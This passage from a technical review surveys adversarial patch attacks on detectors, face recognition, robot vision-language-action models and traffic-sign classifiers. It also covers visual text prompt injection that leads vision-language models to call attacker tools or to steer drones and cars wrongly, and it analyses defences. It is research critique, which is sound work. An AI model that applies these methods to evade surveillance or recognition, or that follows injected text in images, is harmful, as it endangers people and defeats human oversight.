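*Unified Adversarial Patch for Visible-Infrared Cross-modal Attacks in the Physical World* tests how much searching a patch's position adds to searching its shape. The attack has to fool a detector in both visible and infrared images. Against YOLOv3, it succeeded 73.33% of the time when only the shape was searched and 83.33% when shape and position were searched together.

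Average precision measures a detector's accuracy across all confidence thresholds. Adding position to the search increased the loss of average precision from 74% to 88% in infrared images, but reduced it from 99% to 94% in visible images. The search seems to have traded some of its near-total success in visible images for a better result in infrared, where the attack was weaker.

According to Yong and colleagues, earlier experiments of this kind used about 120 pedestrians. If this test did too, the 10-point gain amounts to 12 people, and each rate has a margin of error of 7 or 8 points. The gain could also be much larger or smaller at another threshold. When Yong and colleagues re-ran an earlier version of the same patch on infrared images, it succeeded about 95% of the time with a threshold of 0.8 but 10% with a threshold of 0.6, because it had made most of its targets only slightly harder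 to detect.

Xie, Wen and colleagues (2025) report a far larger effect in *Human-Imperceptible Physical Adversarial Attack for NIR Face Recognition Models*. They attacked systems that recognise faces in near-infrared light, which comes from lamps beside the camera and reflects off the skin. They made their patches from transparent ink that absorbs this light, so the patches appear dark in the camera's image but are almost invisible to people.

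The attack uses four patches. Two numbers give the centre of each patch, and eight more give the distance from the centre to the outline in eight directions. A smooth curve through those eight points forms the outline. Differential evolution searches all 40 numbers together, with 40 candidates per generation and up to 200 generations, or about 8,000 queries per face. The program keeps the ink away from the eyes and mouth.

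The table gives the share of faces that each model failed to recognise.

| Model | Shape and position | Shape only | Position only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNeSt | 72.0% | 4.0% | 18.4% |
| LightCNN | 92.3% | 18.0% | 14.4% |
| LightCNN-DVG | 89.7% | 23.1% | 12.1% |
| LightCNN-Rob | 79.0% | 23.7% | 34.9% |
| Average | 83.3% | 17.2% | 19.9% |

Xie and colleagues conclude that shape and position are both critical. Their position-only figures do not support this well, because they did not search for the best positions for the simple shapes they tested. They optimised shape and position together, then replaced the finished shapes with circles, squares, rectangles or triangles in the same positions. The simple shapes might have worked better elsewhere. A fair test would start with circles and search for their best positions.

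The shape-only figures are more informative because the search could adapt the shapes to the random positions, but random positions are a weak baseline on a face. Four good fixed positions, such as the cheeks and the area between the eyebrows, might have closed much of the 66-point gap. The unified patch's ablation probably had a stronger baseline, because its shape-only attack succeeded on nearly three quarters of its targets.

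Xie and colleagues also compared their ink with patterned glasses, whose content the attacker optimises within a fixed outline. Glasses made using a surrogate model prevented recognition on 38% of faces on average, while the ink's results across the same three datasets average 79%. (The paper's text gives 65% for the ink, which includes attempts to impersonate a chosen person.) The comparison does not show that shape is a better variable than content, because the ink attack could query the target thousands of times and the glasses attack could not.

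### Searching shape and content together

In visible light, a patch's outline and pattern can both contribute to an attack. In *Shape Matters* (2022), Chen and colleagues optimise the two together to attack classifiers for traffic signs and ImageNet photographs. They build the outline from triangles so that the mask varies smoothly with the outline, which lets one gradient step change both the shape and the colours. They found that a particular shape can improve an attack even when the patch is small. According to Yong and colleagues, the method can only make patches in which a straight line from the centre can reach every point without leaving the patch. Xie and colleagues' ink shapes have a similar limit because each is defined by one distance per direction.

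In *Thermally Activated Dual-Modal Adversarial Clothing against AI Surveillance Systems*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2025) designed a black T-shirt with heating pads that reveal a hidden pattern in visible light and create a warm shape in infrared. They first searched for a pad shape that fools an infrared detector, then kept that shape and optimised the colours against a visible-light detector. The position stayed fixed at the top centre of the box around the person.

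A two-stage search usually risks choosing a shape that suits the final content badly. The risk is smaller here because the infrared camera records the shape of the heated area, not the printed colours. The shape may still suit the visible pattern badly, since the first stage never tests it in visible light. To reduce this problem, Long and colleagues carry several good shapes forward from the first stage.

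In visible images from the INRIA dataset, the finished patch hid 54.4% of people from YOLOv3, compared with 34.6% for an earlier patch, AdvYOLO. Long and colleagues made their patch equal in area to the earlier ones and credit its irregular outline for the improvement. Their way of optimising colours may also have differed, so the 20-point gap may not be due to shape alone. By contrast, *BadPatch* (2024) reports that square patches of random noise worked better than irregular ones of the same size. Those irregular outlines had not been optimised for attack, however, so an optimised outline could still work better than a square.

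*MEC-Patch* (Huang, Nie and colleagues, 2026) searches position, shape and content together to hide vehicles from detectors that combine visible and infrared images. Two numbers place the patch on the vehicle and two more set its rounded outline. The program divides the patch into rings and sectors, like a dartboard, and chooses a material for each cell from a fixed list. The search cannot follow a gradient through these discrete choices, so it uses NSGA-II, a genetic algorithm that scores every design on attack success, stealth and area. The algorithm favours designs that no other design matches or beats on all three, so it does not automatically prefer the largest patch.

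Huang and colleagues base their choice of materials on the Stefan–Boltzmann law. A surface at absolute temperature T emits heat at a rate of ε·σ·T⁴ per unit area, where σ is a constant and ε, the emissivity, depends on the material. They use emissivities of 0.15 for polished aluminium and 0.90 for ceramic, so at any shared temperature the ceramic emits six times as much heat as the aluminium. They conclude that the pattern keeps its contrast in different weather.

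This leaves out reflected heat, which Huang and colleagues consider less important in typical driving conditions. But an opaque surface that emits little heat reflects a lot of it. If the patch is at 27°C and its surroundings are at 17°C, adding the reflection lowers the ratio from 6 to about 1.1. If both are at the same temperature, the contrast disappears. Huang and colleagues tested the patches in simulation, so their results may overstate how visible the infrared pattern would be outdoors.

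The infrared studies differ in which variables they search:

| Study | Content | Shape | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Physically Adversarial Infrared Patches with Learnable Shapes and Locations* | Fixed | Searched | Searched through the same mask |
| Yong and colleagues | Fixed | Searched | Nearly fixed |
| *Unified Adversarial Patch for Visible-Infrared Cross-modal Attacks in the Physical World* | Fixed | Searched | Searched with shape |
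| Xie and colleagues | Fixed | Searched | Searched with shape |
| Long and colleagues | Searched after shape | Searched first | Fixed |
| Huang and colleagues | Searched | Searched with content | Searched with content |

### Noise combined with a transformation of the whole image

An attacker can also rotate and shift the whole image, as Engstrom and colleagues did in their tests. These changes can be combined with faint noise on every pixel. If the attacker can use as much of each as when using it alone, the best combination is at least as effective as either one alone.

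The comparison is fairer if noise and rotation share a budget. Let the full amount of noise raise the loss by A and the full rotation raise it by B. If both effects grow in proportion and add up, an attacker who uses a fraction β of the noise and 1 − β of the rotation raises the loss by β·A + (1 − β)·B. This is a weighted average, so it never exceeds the larger of A and B. With A = 4 and B = 3, half of each gives 3.5 and noise alone gives 4, so the attacker should use only noise.

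Mixing can work better if the first part of a transformation does most of the damage. If half the rotation already produces 80% of its effect, half of each gives 2 + 2.4 = 4.4, which is more than 4. Mixing can also work better if the noise makes the model more sensitive to the rotation, so that their combined effect is greater than the sum of their separate effects.

Wan, Deng and Wang (2025), in *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks by an Input Transpose*, offer some evidence of such an interaction. They used one ImageNet classifier to make adversarial noise, then swapped the rows and columns of the finished image before giving it to other classifiers. This transpose mirrors the image and turns it by 90 degrees. The method does not search for the noise and the transformation jointly, because it makes the noise first and transforms every image the same way.

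The transpose alone fools seven classifiers on 43% to 55% of images. The table shows three of the study's seven noise attacks, all made on Inception-v3, and two of the target models. The "expected" column gives the success rate if noise and transpose caused errors independently, which is 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b) for noise rate a and transpose rate b.

| Target | Noise attack | Noise only | Transpose only | Expected | Both |
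|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v4 | TIM | 38.2% | 45.0% | 66.0% | 76.1% |
| Inception-v4 | GI-FGSM | 52.6% | 45.0% | 73.9% | 82.7% |
| Inception-v4 | BSR | 94.2% | 45.0% | 96.8% | 96.8% |
| Hardened Inception-ResNet-v2 | TIM | 22.5% | 46.2% | 58.3% | 70.5% |
| Hardened Inception-ResNet-v2 | GI-FGSM | 6.2% | 46.2% | 49.5% | 56.0% |
| Hardened Inception-ResNet-v2 | BSR | 27.4% | 46.2% | 60.9% | 72.7% |

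Wan and colleagues emphasise that the transpose improved transfer by up to 803%, from 6.2% to 56.0%. Most of that rise comes from errors the transpose causes by itself. But in five of the six rows, the combination beats the expected rate by 6 to 12 percentage points. The model gets some images wrong only when both changes are present, so the noise still has an effect after the transpose.

Wan and colleagues also tried turning the noisy images by just one degree. On the ImageNet photographs, this raised success by 6.5 points on average for noise made on one model and by 11.2 points for noise made on several. It brought no improvement on CIFAR10. They suggest that the small turn shifts patterns in the network's early layers. The turn also blurs the image slightly, because nearly every pixel has to be recomputed from its neighbours, and this might contribute. Shifting the image by a whole number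 of pixels would avoid the blurring.

An attacker with unlimited queries could search for the best angle, and Wan and colleagues found the most promising ones between 210 and 240 degrees. This would still be a two-stage search rather than a joint one, because the attacker would not remake the noise for each angle.

### Transformations used only to compute the noise

Some attacks transform the image many times during the search but leave the final image upright. Liang, Cao and Xiao (2026) do this in *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples* to make noise that transfers from a surrogate model to other models. At each of ten steps, the attack distorts 20 copies of the current image as if a camera had photographed each from a different angle. It then averages the surrogate's gradients over the copies and uses the average to update the noise on the original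 image.

The calculation resembles expectation over transformation, but Liang and colleagues average over viewpoints to make the noise depend less on the details of the surrogate, not to make it survive a change of viewpoint. The target model never receives a distorted image, and the attacker does not choose a best viewpoint.

With a ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the noise fooled eight classifiers, including the surrogate, 82.9% of the time on average. The best earlier method of this type reached 82.2%. Combining the two raised the rate to 85.5% with the same number of copies.

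Liang and colleagues also compared kinds of distortion, with ConViT, a transformer, as the target. Noise made without distortion succeeded on 13.7% of images. Shifts, rotations, scaling and slanting together raised this to 41.3%, and full perspective changes raised it to 49.3%. Elastic distortions, which can bend the image in many more ways, reached 23.0%. Liang and colleagues suggest that bending disrupts the direction of the gradient, while a change of perspective keeps straight lines straight.

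## Tests with printed patches, cameras and deployed systems

A physical patch always differs from the digital patch used in the search. Printing changes its colours, the person applying it may tilt it or misplace it by a few millimetres, and the camera may be at an unexpected angle. A placement is therefore useful in practice only if nearby placements also work.

*A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of test. In a laboratory test, researchers photograph people wearing a patch and feed the pictures to a model or an online service. In a real-world test, people try to fool a complete product, such as a phone's face unlock, through its own camera. The survey cites 26 studies that used laboratory tests and four that used real-world tests. The face-recognition tests described here are laboratory tests,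 including those on commercial services.

### Searching for a place to put an ordinary sticker

Wei and colleagues searched only for a sticker's position and rotation, and they argue that an attack found this way on a computer should also work on a real face. The sticker already exists as an object, so the attack does not depend on a printer reproducing a computed pattern. Successful positions also form clusters, so a sticker applied slightly out of place usually still works.

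The search is a form of differential evolution, the method used in the one-pixel attack. It starts with 120 random placements and improves them for up to 30 generations:

1. It ranks the placements by the probability the model gives to the true identity, lowest first, and stops if the best one already fools the model.
2. Around each of the better placements, it tests eight nearby positions at the same angle and keeps the best as a new candidate.
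3. It makes the other candidates by adding half the difference between two random placements to the best placement so far.
4. Each candidate replaces the old placement if it scores better.

At first, the search scores a change only by how much it lowers the probability of the true identity. Once the top two identities are close in probability, the score also rewards raising the runner-up. Suppose the true identity has a probability of 0.40 and the runner-up 0.35. A change that moves these to 0.38 and 0.20 improves the score under the first rule, but it takes the model further from an error because the gap widens from 0.05 to 0.18.

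The table shows the share of 1,000 faces on which each version of the search succeeded, using digital images and the same sticker.

| Search | FaceNet | SphereFace | CosFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary differential evolution | 29.0% | 21.9% | 31.8% |
| With the changing score | 42.0% | 34.4% | 38.1% |
| With nearby positions | 54.8% | 41.7% | 55.6% |
| With both | 76.3% | 64.1% | 69.8% |

Testing nearby positions helped more than changing the score, which fits the clustering. But the ordinary version may have been at a disadvantage because it records each position as its index in a list of permitted points, so the difference between two indices does not match any consistent direction on the face. A search with separate horizontal and vertical coordinates would be a fairer baseline. Wei and colleagues did not repeat the search with the angle fixed, so the gain from rotation is unknown.

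### Filming the stickers on real faces

A sticker on a cheek bends, and the camera then sees a narrower shape. To allow for this, Wei and colleagues build a 3D model of the face from a photograph and bend the simulated sticker along a parabola, z = a(x − c)² + b. The sticker's true width w and its visible width w′ satisfy

w = ∫ √(1 + 4a²(x − c)²) dx, from 0 to w′

Where the surface slopes away at 45 degrees, the square root is about 1.41, so that part of the sticker appears at 71% of its true width.

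For the physical test, they calculated a placement for each person, attached the real sticker and filmed the person turning their head. They measured the share of video frames in which the model named someone else. They then repeated the test with placements calculated for a sticker that stays flat. The averages below cover the nine people whose results they report.

| Model | Placement calculated with bending | Range across people | Placement calculated without bending |
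|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet | 97.1% | 92.9–98.5% | 53.6% |
| SphereFace | 86.7% | 83.5–91.3% | 44.1% |
| CosFace | 84.7% | 82.3–87.0% | 45.9% |

The physical stickers bent in both tests and only the calculation of where to put them differed, so the gap of about 40 points is good evidence that placement matters on a real face. The claim that placement carries over easily needs qualifying, though, because a placement calculated with the wrong shape lost about half its effect.

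The test did not include a random placement or a good fixed one, such as between the eyebrows, so it does not show how much the search helped. Even the placements calculated for a flat sticker worked in roughly half the frames, so many positions may have had some effect on these people.

The average on FaceNet is also higher than the 76.3% the search achieved on digital images. Filming should not make an attack stronger, so the researchers probably filmed people on whom the digital attack had already worked. They say the published results cover only "some subjects".

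Counting frames also makes the sample look larger than it is, because consecutive frames of one person are very similar. If each person contributes m frames, and frames of the same person have a correlation of ρ, then N frames carry about as much information as

N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With nine people, 100 frames each and a correlation of 0.5, the 900 frames are worth about 18.

The evidence for traffic signs is more limited. On digital images, a well-placed sticker fooled a sign detector 83.5% of the time. For the physical test, Wei and colleagues photographed two real signs at about 1 and 3 metres and at angles of up to 20 degrees. They show example photographs in which the detector read a 100 km/h limit as 40 or 30, but give no success rate.

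### Shifting and turning an optimised pattern

Imprecise application can weaken an optimised pattern more than a sticker. Wei and colleagues (2022), who searched for the pattern and its position together, prepared the pattern for printing by smoothing it at each step, shrinking it to half size and enlarging it again. For example, if neighbouring pixels alternate between 0.1 and 0.9, a one-pixel shift changes every value by 0.8. Averaging them in pairs gives 0.5 everywhere, so the same shift changes nothing inside the pattern. They also printed on photo paper to reproduce the colours more accurately.

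Before printing the finished patches, the researchers tested how far they could shift or rotate them on digital images. The table shows how often the model still identified the wrong person.

| Change to the patch | FaceNet | ArcFace50 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.7% | 72.1% |
| 2-pixel shift | 96.7% | 71.4% |
| 3-pixel shift | 90.6% | 56.9% |
| 5-pixel shift | 79.2% | 53.1% |
| 5° rotation | 93.1% | 63.9% |
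| 15° rotation | 83.2% | 53.2% |

These patches tolerate much more movement than those of Karmon and colleagues, which could fail after a shift of one pixel. The tolerance varies by model. After a 5-pixel shift, 18% of the successful attacks failed on FaceNet and 26% failed on ArcFace50.

Rotating a patch slightly can reduce the attack's success more than shifting it a greater distance. Turning one of these 25 by 30 pixel patches by 5 degrees moves its corners by 1.7 pixels and the rest by less. On ArcFace50, this rotation lowered the attack's success rate by 8 points, while shifting the whole patch by 2 pixels lowered it by less than 1. A person applying a sticker may both shift and rotate it, a combination the study did not test. If the effects of a 5-pixel shift and a 15-degree rotation multiplied, success on ArcFace50 would fall to about 39%.

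### Printed patterns and a commercial service

Wei and colleagues then filmed people wearing the printed patches as they faced the camera and moved their heads slightly. In the table, the digital rates are shares of faces and the filmed rates are shares of frames. "Impersonation" is the usual name for a targeted attack on face recognition.

| Target | Any wrong person, digital | Any wrong person, filmed | Impersonation, digital | Impersonation, filmed |
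|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet | 96.7% | 100.0% | 72.8% | 83.3% |
| ArcFace34 | 72.9% | 75.3% | 50.3% | 65.1% |
| CosFace50 | 62.5% | 62.0% | 40.1% | 46.7% |
| Commercial service | 52.2% | 33.2% | 37.6% | 25.2% |

On the three open models, the filmed success rates are about as high as the digital ones or higher. The researchers filmed only attacks that had already worked digitally, so this doesn't show that printing had no effect. The filmed rates measure how often a successful digital attack still works once printed. On the commercial service, the rate was about a third. If the people filmed resembled the faces in the digital test, an attacker starting with any face would succeed in about 0.522 × 0.332, or 17%, of frames.

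Wei and colleagues attribute the lower attack success rates against the service in digital tests to protective steps such as image compression. Compression removes fine detail, so it may weaken an optimised pattern more than an ordinary sticker. The earlier stickers fooled a commercial service on 39% to 46% of faces, but only in digital tests, so those results can't be used to test this explanation.

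On FaceNet, the patch caused an error in 92.3% of frames when the head turned 25 degrees to the side, but in only 36.4% at 45 degrees. Changing the light barely affected these errors, which occurred in 99.8% of frames, but it cut the success rate of impersonation on FaceNet from 83.3% to 41.4%. Impersonation tolerates less distortion because it requires the model to measure one particular set of features.

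The study does not report how many people were filmed, and it had no filmed tests of patches made for a fixed position. A direct test would be to film the same people twice, once with a patch at the searched position and once with a patch optimised for a standard position such as between the eyebrows, and compare how many people each type of patch worked for.

### A patch whose place follows from the sign

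An attacker can use a traffic sign's outline to place a patch without searching for a position. *The Outline of Deception* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2025) confines the patch to a thin ring along the sign's edge, so that the number or symbol stays visible and the patch is easy to line up. A segmentation model finds the outline, and a generator then optimises only the ring's content. The generator trains on copies of each image with random rotations of up to 15 degrees and small random changes in scale, brightness and contrast. Other terms in its loss keep the ring's colours and texture close to those of the original sign.

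The ring covers less than 10% of the image on average. In digital tests on four sign classifiers, the highest success rates during training ranged from 80% to 92%. On one of the classifiers, the ring did better than the patch of Brown and colleagues, but that patch covered only 3.5% of the image, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of position. Ji and colleagues found that wider rings worked better.

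The physical test used altered signs printed on A4 paper and photographed from 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres, straight on and from 15 degrees to either side. The printed signs fooled the classifier used to make them in 78.3% of cases and three other classifiers in 43.3% to 51.7%. The success rate was similar at all three angles but fell with distance, perhaps because the prints were much smaller than real signs.

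The researchers printed each sign and its ring as one picture, so the ring was perfectly aligned. The test therefore covers printing and viewing angle but not errors in placing the ring on a sign. They also chose the samples that had transferred best between models, which probably raised the success rates.

### Patches for any position in a robot's view

An attacker who cannot control where a patch appears can train it for random positions. Pang, Feng and colleagues did this in *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation* (2026) for vision-language-action models, which choose a robot's movements from a camera image and a written instruction. Developers usually build these models by further training a public vision-language model. Pang's team optimised the patches on the public model alone, then used them against robot models derived from it.

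The patch covers 5% of the view. Each update averages the gradients from eight random patch positions, usually with some rotation and slanting. The loss pushes the model's internal representation of every part of the image away from its normal value and weakens the evidence for the objects named in the instruction.

In testing, the patch appeared at a new random position in each simulated task and stayed there until the task ended. The table gives the robots' average success rates, so a lower number means a stronger attack.

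| Robot model | No patch | Grey patch | Random noise | Optimised patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 68.8% | 48.2% | 49.0% | 33.2% |
| UniVLA | 93.1% | 74.4% | 67.6% | 46.0% |
| π0.5 | 96.6% | 94.4% | 94.6% | 93.6% |

The grey patch alone caused 58% of the total loss on OpenVLA and 40% on UniVLA, so much of the loss comes from hiding part of the view. Compared with grey, the optimised content adds 15 points on OpenVLA and 28 on UniVLA, but almost nothing on π0.5. Pang and colleagues suggest that further training changed π0.5 too much for the patch to carry over, and that the model smooths out disturbances as it refines its movements in repeated steps.

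Pang and colleagues designed their patch to tolerate movement, but they did not train a version for one position, so they did not measure how much this tolerance weakens the attack. Lu and colleagues' fixed corner patch reduced another robot controller's success to zero, but their attack had access to part of the target model, so comparing the two results does not show how much a fixed position helps. Pang and colleagues also did not test their patch on physical robots.

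### Words as the content of the patch

Vision-language models can read text in an image and may follow it as an instruction. An attacker can therefore use a sign with ordinary words as a patch. The words are the patch's content, and its layout includes position, size and rotation.

In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) made such signs to mislead models that steer drones and cars. A language model first proposes phrases and uses the target model's answers to build a list of ten. The attack then searches for the best combination of phrase and colours with the cross-entropy method, which draws random combinations, keeps the best ones and makes similar combinations more likely in the next round.

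The mathematical description of the attack also includes position and rotation, but the main experiments leave these out to save queries. The table shows how often the signs produced the attacker's chosen answer on the images used for the search. The first results column covers signs with optimised colours and a phrase from SceneTAP, an earlier text attack, or, in the driving task, a random phrase from the list. The second covers signs with phrases from the list in plain colours.

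| Task and model | Colours only | Phrases only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing, GPT-4o | 6.3% | 25.5% | 72.8% |
| Drone landing, InternVL | 26.0% | 58.8% | 66.4% |
| Finding a police car, GPT-4o | 0.0% | 86.5% | 92.0% |
| Finding a police car, InternVL | 40.5% | 84.9% | 92.5% |
| Driving, GPT-4o | 58.3% | 66.2% | 84.2% |
| Driving, InternVL | 43.1% | 50.6% | 55.2% |

The choice of words matters more than colour in the landing and police-car tasks. The driving rows do not test this, because both columns draw on the same list of phrases. The size of the colour effect is uncertain, because the "phrases only" test used every phrase on the list, while the full attack used the best one. Some of the 47-point gain for drone landing on GPT-4o may come from dropping weak phrases rather than from colour. Testing the best phrase in black and white would separate the two effects.

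Burbano and colleagues tested layout separately on InternVL, using its gradients to adjust the text's colours, position, rotation and size. The results were essentially the same as without these variables. Layout may matter little once the model can read the text. Alternatively, the search may have stayed close to its starting position, because a position gradient covers only short distances. Testing the same sign at a grid of positions would show which explanation is right.

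They also printed signs and showed them to a small robot car that should have stopped for an obstacle. GPT-4o chose to drive on in 87.8% of cases with a sign on the obstacle, 92.5% with a sign beside it and 4.3% with no sign. For InternVL, the corresponding rates were 54.3%, 42.1% and 17.4%. The better position differed between the models, and the differences between positions were smaller than the reported variation, so the test doesn't clearly show that position matters. A control with a blank sign would show how much of the change came from the words.

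Signs made for a single image involve the same trade-off as patches made for a single position. In the drone-landing task, these signs succeeded on 84.4% of the images used to make them but on only 48.4% of new ones. Signs made for several images at once succeeded on 72.8% of the images used to make them and 71.4% of new ones.

### Varying one part of the layout at a time

Other studies vary one feature of the text at a time. *Repeat-After-Me* (2026) tested whether text in an image could make three commercial models call a software tool for the attacker. Text at the top of the image worked best on all three, with success rates from 47% to 85%. Size and contrast had large effects on Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Text 8 pixels high succeeded 7% and 5% of the time, respectively, while text sized to fill one line succeeded 47% of the time on both. Lowering the contrast until the text almost matched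 the background reduced the success rate to zero on both models. Gemini 3.1 Pro was less sensitive to size, with rates of 65% to 88% across the fixed sizes.

*Exploring Typographic Visual Prompts Injection Threats in Cross-Modality Generation Models* (2025) similarly found that larger and more opaque text generally worked better, while the effect of position varied between models. *Image-based Prompt Injection* (2026) kept the text in the centre and reported that attacks became unreliable below a certain size. That threshold was the largest size tested, so larger text might have worked better.

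Legibility could explain most of these effects. *Reading Between the Pixels* (2026) changed the size, rotation, sharpness and contrast of text, then used separate models to measure how closely each image matched the words it contained. Attacks succeeded less often as the match worsened, with correlations between −0.71 and −0.93 across four target models. Words keep their meaning wherever the model can read them, unlike a pixel pattern, which can fail after a small shift even though it looks the same.

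Testing one feature at a time can miss how features interact. In *Repeat-After-Me*, the default setting fits the whole sentence on one line, so longer instructions have smaller letters. The most persuasive wording may be too small to read, so an attacker would have to choose the wording and size together.

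## Evidence from defences against patches at any position

Adversarial training adds attacked images to the training data. A model trained this way on patches at one position may still be vulnerable to patches at others, so testing it across positions shows how much its weakness depends on where the patch is. Certified defences prove that no patch of a given size, at any position, can change a particular prediction. A failed proof can show which parts of the image the model depends on.

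### Training with four placement rules

Rao and colleagues trained small ResNets on CIFAR10 and on GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs in 43 classes. They used the same 8 by 8 pixel patches as before, kept them off the centre of the image and placed them by four rules:

- The fixed rule puts the patch three pixels in from the top left corner.
- The random rule draws a new position for each attempt and leaves the patch there.
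- The four-direction search is their alternating attack, which starts at a random position and tests moves up, down, left and right after each content step.
- The one-direction search is a cheaper version that tests a single random direction each time.

They trained one model with each rule, using 25 content steps per patch and leaving half of every batch clean. For comparison, they trained another model on patches of random colours at random positions. They attacked every model with all four rules, making 33 attempts per image. The table gives the robust test error. "Searched" refers to attacks that used the four-direction search.

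| Training patches | Signs, corner | Signs, random | Signs, searched | CIFAR10, corner | CIFAR10, random | CIFAR10, searched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5% | 95.4% | 98.8% | 99.9% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Random colours | 6.7% | 69.2% | 79.9% | 94.5% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| Fixed corner | 3.0% | 85.6% | 93.9% | 63.4% | 82.1% | 85.1% |
| Random position | 3.4% | 11.3% | 16.4% | 51.0% | 60.9% | 63.3% |
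| One-direction search | 3.1% | 7.6% | 10.4% | 40.4% | 54.2% | 62.8% |
| Four-direction search | 3.3% | 7.4% | 10.6% | 27.9% | 39.6% | 45.1% |

On the undefended sign classifier, moving the patch from the fixed corner to random positions raised the error by 83 percentage points, and searching for the best position added another 3. About 96% of the total gain therefore came from moving the patch out of one poor position. The corner of a cropped sign photograph often shows background, which may be why a patch there did so little. The random attack could try 33 positions on each image, so it was also a rough position search.

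On CIFAR10, a patch in the same corner fooled the undefended model almost every time. Comparing only with a fixed corner would have made position look irrelevant on CIFAR10 and decisive on the other dataset.

Training on corner patches protected the sign classifier in that corner but hardly anywhere else. Its error at random positions was higher than that of the model trained on random colours. Rao and colleagues suggest that position may matter more than content for robustness. On CIFAR10, however, the model trained on corner patches did much better at random positions than the one trained on random colours, so their results do not support this as a general rule.

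Training at random positions cut the sign classifier's error under the searched attack from 98.8% to 16.4%, and training with either search cut it to about 10%. None of this training reduced accuracy on clean images by much. On CIFAR10, clean error was 9.7% after normal training and 8.8% after training with the four-direction search. The search-trained model also resisted universal patches. For one target class, these patches raised the normally trained model's error to 74.8%, but the search-trained model's error was only 9.1%, close to its error on clean images.

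### The cost of searching for positions during training

Testing where to move a patch takes extra forward passes, so Rao and colleagues repeated the training with 50 forward passes per patch for every rule. The table gives the error under the four-direction attack.

| Training rule | Content steps | CIFAR10 | Signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random position | 50 | 35.7% | 20.0% |
| One-direction search | 25 | 62.8% | 10.4% |
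| Four-direction search | 10 | 56.5% | 23.2% |

On CIFAR10, the order reversed, and training with patches at random positions gave by far the most robust model, even against an attacker that searched for positions.

Training at random positions used the same number of forward passes as the four-direction search but more computation, because it took more content steps, and each of these also needs a backward pass to compute the gradient. If a backward pass takes as much computation as a forward one, training at random positions used 100 passes per patch and the four-direction search used 60. This difference does not explain the reversal, because the earlier version of the four-direction search, with 25 content steps, used 150 passes by the same count and its error was still higher, at 45.1% compared with 35.7%.

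A more likely explanation is that random placement already covers the whole image. Over 200 rounds on 50,000 images, half of them patched, training uses about 5 million patches. An 8 by 8 patch has 336 permitted positions, so each comes up about 15,000 times. The model lacked training on strong patch content at those positions. Doubling the number of steps used to optimise the content lowered the error of the model trained at random positions from 63.3% to 35.7%, a larger improvement than the position search had brought.

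On traffic signs, the one-direction search remained the best rule, and extra content steps did not help the model trained at random positions. This may be because a patch's harm depends so much on its position on the sign. Random placement uses part of the training on harmless positions such as the corner, while a search moves towards harmful ones. The one-direction search also left enough steps for optimising the content, whereas the four-direction search left only ten. Rao and colleagues give one figure per setting and do not report how much results varied between training runs, so the smaller differences might not recur.

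The reversal applies to training, and attackers still gain from searching. Against the CIFAR10 model trained at random positions with 25 steps, an attack with 3 attempts of 50 steps caused 16.8% error at random positions and 25.7% with the four-direction search. With the full 33 attempts, which also had more steps, the errors were 60.9% and 63.3%. With many attempts, random positions thus caused almost as much error as the search, though the search also used more forward passes.

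### Weak positions after training

Rao and colleagues mapped the weak positions on example images by running the four-direction search from 1,000 random starts and recording where the patches ended up. Patches at nearly every permitted position could cause errors in the normally trained model and in the one trained with random colours. After adversarial training, the successful patches were confined to a few places. On one image, none of the 1,000 attempts fooled the model trained with the four-direction search.

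The error rates show a similar change. On CIFAR10, the searched attack caused only 0.1 percentage points more error than the corner attack on the undefended model, but 17 points more on the model trained with the four-direction search. The undefended model failed at almost every patch position, so any effect of position could not show up in its error rate.

The maps are an imperfect record of where the model is vulnerable. Each attempt had only ten steps to optimise the patch's content, too few to produce the strongest patches. The search also moved patches towards places where the loss was high, and many settled at positions where they still failed to change the answer. A dense cluster on the map therefore shows where the search tends to go, so the model's weak spots can be identified only from the separate map of successful attempts.

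### Training with generated patches and sampled positions

Li and Ji trained their generator and the classifier in turns, instead of running a new search for each image. The classifier learns to classify images correctly despite the generator's patches. As it becomes robust to patches in one area, the generator can place them in another.

The training patches were 70 by 70 pixels on faces and ImageNet photographs, and 7 by 7 on traffic signs. Li and Ji compared the result with adversarial training on patches placed by Wu and colleagues' grey-rectangle search. The table gives accuracy under the strongest version of each test attack.

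| Training | Glasses on faces | Stickers on signs | LaVAN on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.0% | 24.3% | 0.1% |
| Grey search | 85.9% | 90.8% | 50.6% |
| Generator | 94.9% | 94.6% | 53.2% |

Models trained against moving squares were also protected against attacks with different shapes, which is good evidence that they had not just memorised the generator's patches. On ImageNet, the training lowered accuracy on clean images from 76.6% to 62.2%. None of the test attacks searched for a position, so the results do not show how well the defended models would perform against a patch at their weakest position.

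Wei and colleagues, who introduced DOPatch, did test defended models with position searches. They trained a face classifier on images with a sticker of fixed content, drawing its placements from DOPatch's distributions, which they kept updating against the classifier. They compared this with training at random positions and with Li and Ji's generator. The table gives the success rates of two attacks that search for a sticker's placement, one without a surrogate and one that adjusts a distribution learned on FaceNet.

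| Training | FaceNet, search | FaceNet, distribution | ArcFace, search | ArcFace, distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 42.2% | 83.0% | 43.7% | 53.2% |
| Random positions | 21.2% | 31.4% | 12.8% | 2.2% |
| Li and Ji's generator | 11.4% | 15.4% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| DOPatch distributions | 4.5% | 6.0% | 7.8% | 1.4% |

Training on random positions provided much of the protection, especially on ArcFace, where it lowered the distribution attack's success by 51 points. Training on harmful positions added more protection on FaceNet. Rao and colleagues similarly found that the benefit of searching for positions during training depended on the dataset.

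Training with more bell curves in the distribution also made FaceNet harder to attack. The search succeeded on 12.9% of faces when Wei and colleagues trained the model with one curve, 4.8% with three and 4.5% with five. This fits their earlier finding that many faces have several clusters of weak positions.

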